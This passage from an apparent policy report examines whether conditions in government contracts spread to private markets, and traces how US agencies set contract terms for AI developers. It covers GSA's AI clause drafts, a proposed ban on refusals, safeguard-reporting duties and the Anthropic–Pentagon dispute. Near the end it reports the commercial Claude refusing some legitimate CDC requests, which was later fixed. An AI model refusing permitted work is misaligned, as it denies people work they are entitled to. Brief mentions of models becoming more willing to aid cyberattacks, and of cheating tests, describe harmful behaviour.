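But one of Belenzon and Cioaca's findings may matter more for frontier developers than the average effect. In the earlier version of their paper, contracts increased research that firms struggle to profit from, including work that rivals used in their own patents. Some AI safety research is like this. A better way to detect deceptive behavior in a model would help every developer, so the company that found it wouldn't get the full reward. The prospect of a large contract could make such research worthwhile even for a company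 with plenty of private customers. No one has tested this on AI companies, and all these studies measured how much firms researched, sold or grew, not whether their products became safer.

The results on growth and investment apply better to smaller AI companies than to frontier developers. A domestic developer that can't find its first large customer is much more like the firms in the Air Force and Brazilian studies than OpenAI is. Cioaca also studied $42 billion of research contracts with high-tech start-ups and found that the slower-growing firms benefited most. The money that South Korea's rule directs to companies such as Upstage and Motif Technologies could therefore help them more than it would help a frontier developer.

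## Do conditions in public contracts change what firms sell to everyone else?

They sometimes do, but the best evidence comes from outside the technology industry. When Californian cities required green public buildings, private developers built more green buildings too. US federal contractors that had to try to hire more Black workers kept doing so after their contracts ended. The record in technology is weaker. A federal rule on accessible software led more reliably to wider use of a form than to wider use of accessible software. Some suppliers met security rules by making separate versions for government. Airbags became common only once a regulation forced carmakers to act.

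### Green buildings in California

A non-profit group launched LEED, an American certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, in 1998. A building earns points for measures ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land, and more points bring a higher grade. In the 2000s, many Californian cities began to require LEED certification for new public buildings. Irvine, for example, applied the rule to public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet, but not to private developments.

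Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested whether private developers followed cities' green rules for public buildings without being required to. Cities with these rules were larger, richer and greener than others, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had no rule but had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a sign of residents' environmental tastes. They left out seven cities that also imposed green requirements on private builders.

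For each year a city's rule was in force, developers there registered 2.1 more private buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities did. The effect is large, since the average city in the comparison had only 7.4 private registrations in eight years. The rules also added about 0.56 public buildings a year, so there were almost four extra private buildings for every extra public one. Registration only declares an intention to seek the certificate, though most registered buildings seem to get one.

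The effect also appeared in cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one. In 80 such cities, developers registered 0.15 more private buildings a year than in similar cities elsewhere. The average over the whole period was 1.3. This makes it less likely that developers were simply responding to favourable treatment from planning officials in the cities with rules.

Simcoe and Toffel considered several explanations for the effect. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, it should have been larger in small cities with little competition. It wasn't larger in either. The remaining explanation is that architects and contractors didn't want to train in LEED without customers, developers didn't want to build to the standard without trained people, and the rules broke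 this deadlock by guaranteeing some work on public buildings. The number of accredited professionals grew faster both in the cities with rules and in neighboring cities.

Simcoe and Toffel cite a similar case, in which the economist Kenneth Corts found that when governments bought vehicles that could run on ethanol, more local filling stations supplied it.

The green-building result has some weaknesses. The study compared the same cities before and after they adopted a rule, and found a positive but not statistically significant effect on private building. The effect was significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had begun training at a faster rate before the rules took effect. They may have been anticipating the rules, or interest in green building may have been growing across the region. The study also didn't measure whether the extra buildings used less energy.

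The LEED green building standard had advantages that many products lack. Government accounts for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair, certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more, and the standard was new enough for government demand to affect its adoption. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where government is a small customer, as it is for frontier developers.

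### Hiring by federal contractors

From 1965 until President Trump revoked it in 2025, an executive order required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in hiring. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each of its workplaces. Each plan compared the workforce with the qualified people available locally and set goals for closing any gaps. The order covered all of a firm's workplaces, including those that did no government work.

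The government enforced the order lightly. In 2004 it reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered. An estimated 500,000 or more companies had held a federal contract since 1972, but by 2001 the government had banned only 43 from federal contracts, and it later readmitted about 60% of those 43. Smaller penalties were more common. In 2004, settlements brought $34.5 million to more than 9,000 workers.

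Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used employment records from 1978 to 2004 to follow 36,030 workplaces whose firms became federal contractors and later stopped. He compared them with about 162,000 whose firms never held a federal contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Five years after it, the share had risen about 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors, from an average of roughly 14%. It rose another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, when the order no longer applied.

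These are small changes for one workplace, but a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

Miller thinks the order led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools. A firm that has paid for these has little reason to abandon them. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and managers may instead have changed their beliefs about Black applicants, or new employees may have recommended people they knew for jobs.

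The Black share of employees grew just as much at former contractors that never won another contract, and a higher share didn't make a firm more likely to become a contractor in the first place. These findings suggest that the hope of winning another contract doesn't explain why the share kept growing after firms stopped being contractors.

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. Fidan Kurtulus, who used some of the same records, found an immediate rise of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within as little as four years. Miller argues that her method understates the effect because it compares contractors with a group that includes former contractors, whose hiring had also changed. That is a good objection if the change lasts, but that is still disputed. A contract may also affect hiring in ways unrelated to the order.

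Other public programmes have had less lasting effects. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (2026) finds that after states stopped favouring firms owned by women and minorities when awarding contracts, the firms that had been contractors gradually shrank and fewer new ones entered. Those programmes gave firms work that ended when the preference did, whereas the federal order seems to have changed how firms recruited.

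### Accessible software

Sellers usually fill in a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, to show that their software meets Section 508, the US law on accessible technology. Tillipman argues that other buyers began to demand the same form, which helped make accessibility normal in commercial products.

The form has spread. According to UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*, the University of Washington scores a seller's completed form before it buys or renews a database and negotiates accessibility terms into the contract. The University of Idaho Library calls the completed form the leading format of its kind in the world.

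It is much less clear that the products improved as much as the paperwork suggests, because sellers assess their own products. DeLancey (2015), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, automatically scanned products that libraries buy and found that 19.6% of 189 claims on the sellers' accessibility forms were wrong. The scans covered only three pages of each product and couldn't test anything that needs human judgement. *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* cites a later study that tested products by hand and found that only 10% of the forms were accurate. The librarians, accessibility specialists and purchasing officers interviewed for the paper tended to see the forms as marketing.

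Federal agencies often don't check whether the technology they buy is accessible to people with disabilities. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, which covers 212 agencies and subdivisions, fewer than 30% said they almost always test what suppliers deliver. On a five-point scale, agencies averaged 3.44 for including accessibility in their purchasing, 2.00 for testing products and fixing problems, and 1.96 for how accessible their technology actually was. The last score also covers web pages and documents that agencies produce themselves, so suppliers are only partly responsible for it.

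Section 508 has probably made some commercial software more accessible, but Tillipman gives no measurements of this, and other disability laws also push companies to do it.

### Security rules for cloud services and defence contractors

FedRAMP is the US government's program for vetting cloud services, which store data or run software on a supplier's computers. The supplier documents its security, an outside assessor tests it, and agencies can then reuse the result instead of repeating the same checks. The process can cost a supplier hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which discourages small firms from selling to agencies.

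FedRAMP's influence extends beyond federal agencies. Emily Royall, who led San Antonio's testing of new technology, lists it among the certifications that local governments already use to manage risk. Ordinary customers don't necessarily get the same security, however, because some companies sell separate products to government. Amazon and Microsoft run separate government clouds for sensitive work, and Anthropic sells Claude for Government alongside its commercial service. Businesses may benefit from what these companies learn about security, but nobody has measured by how much.

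The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors already had to protect this information, but they mostly assessed their own compliance, and many fell short. Under CMMC, some still assess themselves, while those with more sensitive work need an outside assessment. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 every three years, on top of the cost of the security itself.

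CMMC is the least likely of these schemes to change what firms sell to other customers. It covers how a contractor protects the Pentagon's information, not how secure its products are. A contractor can also move its defence work onto a separate network and leave the rest of its business unchanged. A firm that sells little to the Pentagon may find it cheaper to give up those sales than to comply.

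### How quickly guidance becomes a requirement

FedRAMP and CMMC are Tillipman's main examples of preferences becoming requirements. The dates support her claim about the direction of change, but they also show that the change can be slow.

| Scheme | First step | Binding form | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | Congress passes a version with no real enforcement, 1986 | Enforceable standards take effect, 2001 | 15 years |
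| FedRAMP | White House guidance to agencies, 2011 | Congress writes the scheme into law, 2022 | 11 years |
| CMMC | Executive order on sensitive information, 2010 | Pentagon begins adding the requirement to contracts, 2025 | 15 years |

These dates make FedRAMP's delay look longer than it was. The 2011 guidance already instructed agencies to use the scheme, so suppliers had to take it seriously long before Congress acted. CMMC took so long partly because contractors fought it, and they won narrower rules as well as more time.

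Tillipman also chose schemes that became requirements. A fair test would include guidance that agencies ignored or later dropped, which people are less likely to remember. Even if her pattern is typical, a condition that takes 11 years to become a requirement would be far too slow for AI models, which developers replace within months.

### Energy-efficient office equipment

The US government has favoured computers with the Energy Star label, which marks products that use less electricity. Simcoe and Toffel cite research suggesting that this encouraged manufacturers to develop more efficient electronics. The claim is plausible but not well tested, because manufacturers had other reasons to cut power use, such as extending laptop battery life.

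Energy efficiency should spread from government purchases to private ones more easily than most features. Manufacturers originally certified their own products, but anyone with a power meter could check their claims. Private customers also save on electricity, so a manufacturer gains little by keeping a less efficient design for them.

However, Simcoe and Toffel point out that a pass mark may lead firms to aim just above the threshold, including some that would otherwise have gone further.

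### Airbags in government cars

In the early 1980s, American carmakers had the technology for airbags but didn't want to install them. The General Services Administration decided to order 5,000 cars with driver's-side airbags for the government's fleet. General Motors opposed the idea, and only Ford bid. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, paid the extra cost of the airbags.

The government openly hoped to influence the wider market. When the cars arrived, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said in a speech, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), that the order showed "how the government can use its purchasing power to promote advances in safety". She wanted carmakers to offer airbags to the public and companies to buy cars with airbags for their fleets.

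Ford offered the airbag to the public on two 1986 models, and several insurers bought cars with it, but few were sold. Martin Albaum describes the result in *Safety Sells*, a history published by the IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers. The airbag cost more than $800, and dealers had to order it specially. The institute had expected about 17,500 sales in 1986, but Ford had sold only 749 of the cars by February 1987. A sales drive raised the total to 1,453 by May, when Ford temporarily cut the price of the airbag to $295. By then the government was a much bigger customer than the public. It had just ordered another 1,500 cars for $12 million, bringing its total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

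The government's cars did provide good evidence that airbags worked. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) covers these cars and 539 police cars fitted with airbags. The airbags inflated in 167 crashes, and none of the drivers whose injuries were known was severely hurt. Only two airbags inflated without a crash, both in parked, empty cars. Carmakers had long argued that airbags might be unreliable, so this record was useful to their opponents.

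Regulation had a much larger effect on sales. In July 1984, before Ford had delivered the government's cars, Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. The rule applied to 10% of cars from the 1987 model year and to all cars by 1990. A car with an airbag could earn extra credit towards the early targets. In 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to keep giving credit for cars with an airbag only on the driver's side, and said it would then probably fit one to most of its American-made family cars by 1990. NHTSA agreed in 1987.

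The three big American carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, conclude that the race to install airbags was "to a great extent forced by regulation". Customers also mattered, because they had begun to care more about safety and disliked automatic belts, a cheaper way for carmakers to meet the rule. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory.

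The federal order probably helped Ford develop an airbag it could sell and gave the public some reason to trust airbags. But without the regulation, airbags might have remained an expensive option that few people chose.

### When a condition spreads

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to matter most.

| Condition | Who checked compliance | Could a firm comply for government alone? | Who copied it | Evidence that the change itself spread |
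|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green buildings | The non-profit group behind LEED | Yes, but trained architects also worked for private clients | Private developers and neighbouring cities | Fairly strong |
| Contractors' hiring | Government reviewers, at about 1% of workplaces a year | No, the order covered the whole firm | No copying needed | Fairly strong, though its size is disputed |
| Accessible software | Mostly the seller | Yes, but one product was often cheaper | Universities and other large buyers | Strong for the form, weak for the products |
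| FedRAMP | Outside assessors | Yes, with a separate government cloud | Some local governments | Weak |
| CMMC | The contractor or an outside assessor | Yes, with a separate network | Main contractors, for their suppliers | Very weak |
| Energy Star computers | Manufacturers at first | Yes, but with little to gain | Private buyers who wanted lower bills | Weak |
| Airbags | Anyone who inspected the car | Yes, as an optional extra | Insurers | Strong for availability, but regulation explains most later sales |

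A clear standard can matter more than a buyer's size. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes how San Antonio tested AI products in nearly 30 pilots and then wrote its own requirements into contracts, but found that it lacked the market power to make them work. Yet every city with a green-building rule in Simcoe and Toffel's matched group was much smaller than San Antonio. Architects who trained in LEED for one city could use the qualification anywhere, while AI companies gained little elsewhere from meeting San Antonio's requirements. Royall proposes that cities agree on shared tests and buy together.

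Someone other than the seller also needs to be able to check compliance cheaply. A builder pays about $2,000 for LEED certification, and anyone can see whether a car has an airbag. Accessibility is harder to judge, and the people who buy software often aren't the ones who need a screen reader. If buyers accept a form without testing the product, a seller can satisfy them by improving the form without making the product more accessible. Hiring is a partial exception, since firms changed their hiring even though reviews were rare, perhaps because they had to report on their workforce every year.

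Under the earlier model of a developer's choices, the cost of a separate version also matters. But conditions can affect other customers through what firms learn as well as through the product itself. Cities could have had green public buildings without changing private ones, but architects and contractors took their new skills to other clients. Contractors' recruitment methods carried over in much the same way. A condition that makes a firm learn something useful may therefore have a longer-lasting effect than one that adds a feature the firm can remove.

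Other buyers are more likely to copy a condition if they benefit from it. Property developers could charge higher rents for LEED buildings, and insurers wanted airbags because they would reduce injuries. But most drivers in 1987 didn't think an airbag was worth $800, and the government's purchase of a few thousand cars with airbags didn't change that.

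## How has the US government used contract terms on AI developers?

The US government has used contract terms mainly to protect its own data and to discourage political bias in models' answers. In March 2026 GSA, the federal purchasing agency, also proposed barring AI systems sold to agencies from refusing work because of a developer's own policies. It dropped that demand in June after suppliers objected. The rule it issued in the autumn requires companies to report when a model's safeguards get weaker but doesn't prohibit weakening them.

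### The first rules on bias

In 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI, one about how agencies use it and one about how they buy it. Both instruct agencies, so they affect companies only through contract terms. The first requires agencies to assess the impact of AI. The second defines "American AI" as systems developed and produced in the United States. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its contract clause, drew on both. It would have required suppliers to provide information for impact assessments on request and to use only American AI.

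A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be politically neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas" (GSA's draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the example). OMB then issued a memorandum on the principles, and agencies began writing them into contracts.

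The Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to include a clause on the principles in applicable contracts, and warns that a breach may end the contract. Tillipman reports that the department also treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid. A company that falsely certified its model as unbiased could therefore lose the work and face a claim under the False Claims Act. This is a serious risk, given how hard it is to measure political neutrality.

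### The June 2026 order and NSPM-11

In June 2026, President Trump signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an order on AI models that may be dangerous, especially in cyberattacks. Officials must develop classified tests to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision, and a developer may ask for it while its model is still in development.

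The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This is meant to let critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences early. The order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it doesn't prevent the NSA director from designating a model without a request from its developer. Officials had until August 1 to design the tests and the voluntary scheme.

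Within days of the order, the government issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum with much harsher consequences. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which the firm is only a subcontractor. Unlike the Energy Department's clause, which concerns a model's output, NSPM-11 concerns the company's conduct, so a developer could lose work even if its product met every requirement.

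### The proposed ban on refusals

Of these rules, GSA's clause 552.239-7001 has changed the most in public. GSA first planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies order goods and services. Contractors would have had 60 days to accept it. They could ask for an exception, but Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) warns that GSA's contracting officers often refuse.

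Two terms in the March draft would have weakened developers' control over how agencies used their models. One would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the other, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft exempted developers from having to retrain a model or alter its weights.

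A developer can restrict a model through a usage policy that customers agree to, through filters that check requests and answers while the model runs, or through training. Suppose a developer's policy forbids tracking individuals, and a filter blocks requests to do it. If the law allowed an agency to track someone, the term would have prevented the developer from relying on its policy and would probably have required it to switch off the filter. The developer could have left in place any training that made the model refuse. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) also interprets the term as limiting filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires.

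This would probably have loosened safeguards for government users only, because a filter runs outside the model and a developer can switch it off for one customer much more cheaply than it can train a second model. But federal agencies have powers of surveillance and force that most customers lack, so their use of an unfiltered model may carry more risk.

GSA removed both terms in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. GSA issued its final text on September 28, to take effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final text in detail and does not mention either term returning.

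The October text of the GSA's AI contract clause overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because the text doesn't ban refusals, a developer's safety policy has much less to conflict with. But an agency that negotiates its own contracts, as the Pentagon does, can still demand that developers allow any lawful use.

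### How the rest of the clause changed

| Term | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI supplied or used under GSA's schedule contracts | Government data that a language model processes under any GSA contract, with exceptions for incidental use | Language models and tools the government buys; contractors' internal tools are mostly exempt |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use American models as much as possible | Some foreign-control terms don't pass down to fully open models and open-source components |
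| Political bias | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractors must "ensure" that models follow them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of AI company | Applies to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Weaker safeguards | Report within seven days | Report within seven days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | Report within seven days |
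| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Liability for the cost of removing a system | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

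Under both drafts, the government would own everything its staff typed into a model and everything the model produced for them. Suppliers couldn't use this material to train models for other customers or to guide their own sales and strategy. This would keep them from having the kind of advantage that Chinese facial-recognition companies gained from police video.

In October GSA also defined "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works. For instance, a sudden rise in an agency's questions about one country's ports might reveal a secret investigation even if no single question did. When a contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and any custom models it trained for the agency, including backups, unless the agency instructs otherwise in writing.

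### Which objections worked

Suppliers won most of the changes they wanted. In April, CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, asked GSA to leave out incidental uses of AI, such as a commercial tool with AI built in, and the June draft did. CGP then complained that it was still unclear when a model had "processed" government data. In October, GSA limited the clause to AI that the government is buying, but it also included document and productivity tools whose AI is an important feature.

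The dispute over flow-down is more important for frontier developers, because agencies often buy their models through other companies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to answer for its AI provider's compliance, even though it used the provider's model on standard online terms it couldn't negotiate. The June draft divided the duties among developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties still reached companies that might have no part in the government's contract.

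Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach in October. The change makes the clause easier for small contractors to comply with but narrows its scope. A developer that lets another company run its model and never handles an agency's data itself may no longer be subject to the flow-down terms.

PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had also complained that the June duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components. GSA partly conceded by not requiring contractors to pass the foreign-control terms down to open-source components or fully open models. A model with only its weights published is not exempt, so the October text still makes it hard to sell agencies a product built on most Chinese models.

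Other protections for suppliers had already appeared in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets and a requirement that the government give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA did not.

Civil-liberties groups concentrated on the unbiased AI principles, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn objected to in a joint letter. Large suppliers, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected to them, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA removed most of this language in October, but because both the civil-liberties groups and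 the suppliers had opposed it, it is impossible to tell which of them persuaded GSA.

Tillipman's influence is easier to trace. At a GSA hearing in July, Tillipman proposed a test for which records about the government's use of AI deserve protection. The criteria were whether the information was tied to government use, whether it revealed how the government operates, and whether someone could work out how the government operates by combining several records. GSA's definition of usage context uses almost the same criteria.

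### What remains of the bias rules

The June draft was stricter than the March one about political bias. Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor could no longer defend itself by showing it had made reasonable commercial efforts. GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including its choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and system prompts.

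In October GSA replaced this requirement with a duty to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Tillipman welcomed the changes, saying they show how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

Agencies can still ask for documents about the unbiased AI principles, even though the clause no longer lists them, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, thinks the new wording still leaves officials some room to pressure a company, though much less than before.

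This term could affect ordinary users more than the ban on refusals would have, because it covers how a developer trains its model. Training a separate frontier model for the government would be very expensive, so a developer that changed its training to satisfy an agency would probably change the model everyone uses. But developers want accurate models anyway, and "reasonable efforts" is a lenient standard, so many may decide they already comply.

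### Reporting weaker safeguards

The most useful safety term requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that reduces a model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. The contractor must also explain the purpose of the change, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

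The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem. If a developer updates a model on March 1 and discovers on March 20 that it has become more willing to help with cyberattacks, the contractor may not have to report this until March 27 or later. By then, agencies could have used the updated model for almost four weeks. The term also gives a developer little reason to look for problems, since no report is due until someone finds one.

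GSA kept this duty in all three versions, including the March draft, in which it tried to ban refusals. The government therefore wanted to know when a developer had weakened a model's safeguards, but it also wanted some of those safeguards removed for its own use. An agency has good reason to want both, since a model that has become easier to trick puts the agency at risk, and one that refuses its orders is inconvenient.

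Before a contractor withdraws a model, the clause also requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can run its own tests on the new version during that time. If another company controls the withdrawal, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

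### Testing and suspension

GSA has the right to run automated tests of the product as its staff actually use it, and to choose what to measure, including bias, truthfulness and safety. The March draft did not require GSA to show suppliers its tests. The June draft required this only if GSA penalised a supplier for bias. Secrecy makes the tests harder to cheat, but also makes it harder for a supplier to prove that a test was unfair.

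These tests cover products that agencies are using or about to use. They don't delay a model's public release, and an agency that found a dangerous flaw could not use this term to make the developer fix it for anyone else.

The government's power to suspend a model grew in October. The earlier drafts allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final text allows it "at any time". Agencies could already end most contracts at will, but suspension is quicker and easier to reverse. It would also cut off a developer's income immediately where an agency pays by use. An official could use it to respond to a serious safety problem or to punish a company for an unwelcome answer.

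### Three routes from voluntary to required

Tillipman argues that agencies could make the June order's voluntary testing compulsory in practice. She describes three ways this could happen.

Congress could write the requirement into law, as it did for accessible technology with Section 508. This is the most open route and the hardest for a later president to reverse, but no law supports the testing scheme, and Congress may never pass one.

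The executive branch could instead add the requirement to federal purchasing rules. An agency can avoid waiting for the full process by issuing a "deviation" from the existing rules, which it can use immediately. GSA did this with its AI clause, which took effect less than eight months after the first draft. An AI requirement could therefore arrive sooner than the slow pace of FedRAMP and CMMC suggests.

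The third route needs no new rule. An agency could favor bidders that take part in the testing, or consider participation when judging whether a company is fit to hold a contract. Main contractors could also require it of developers. GSA's clause drew more than 75 comments over the summer, but companies would find this preference harder to fight because it would be spread across thousands of separate purchases. A losing bidder could challenge the terms it could see, but might not be able to challenge the classified test the terms rely on.

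The government already has some of the means to influence AI developers through purchasing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, agreed in March to support evaluations for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models. The June order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that takes part could gain customers.

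Tillipman made this argument in June, before the August deadline, so it is a prediction based on how earlier schemes developed. Taking part might also matter less to buyers than she expects, because the "covered" label means that a model is risky enough to need special handling, not that it has been certified as safe. Some agencies might prefer a model without the label.

### Promises and changes in practice

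Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would comply and give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic praised the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", but that statement did not commit it to comply. Both companies had reasons to cooperate besides safety. They sell to the government, and they had seen it try to exclude Anthropic from federal work over a contract dispute. The appeals court in Washington later backed the Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes.

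Some testing began before the June order, under voluntary agreements rather than purchase contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. These agreements changed how developers test their models. The hope of winning government business may have encouraged companies to sign, but they may also have wanted to avoid regulation.

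The public is also less likely to learn whether these tests lead developers to change their models. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. The testing continued.

GSA's clause has been in force only since October 19, and some of its terms require little beyond what developers already do. On September 30, Anthropic told all its customers that it would retire an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Zava counts 61 days of notice, about twice the 30 days that GSA asks contractors to allow for testing a major new version.

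## What happened when a developer refused the government's terms?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department shut the company out of military work, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic kept both restrictions. One court has since blocked most of the penalties, but another has let the department keep excluding Claude from its systems.

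### The contract and the two forbidden uses

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic gained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

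Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude through training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic can't read what the Pentagon asks the model.

By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of this policy was already looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

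### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so the demand no longer applied only to Anthropic.

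Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

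Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump announced on social media that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

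The Pentagon formally applied the label on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

### The government's case

Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military operates. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans, which a commander under attack would hardly have time to do.

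Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company didn't object to that use.

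There was also some evidence that safeguards could hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

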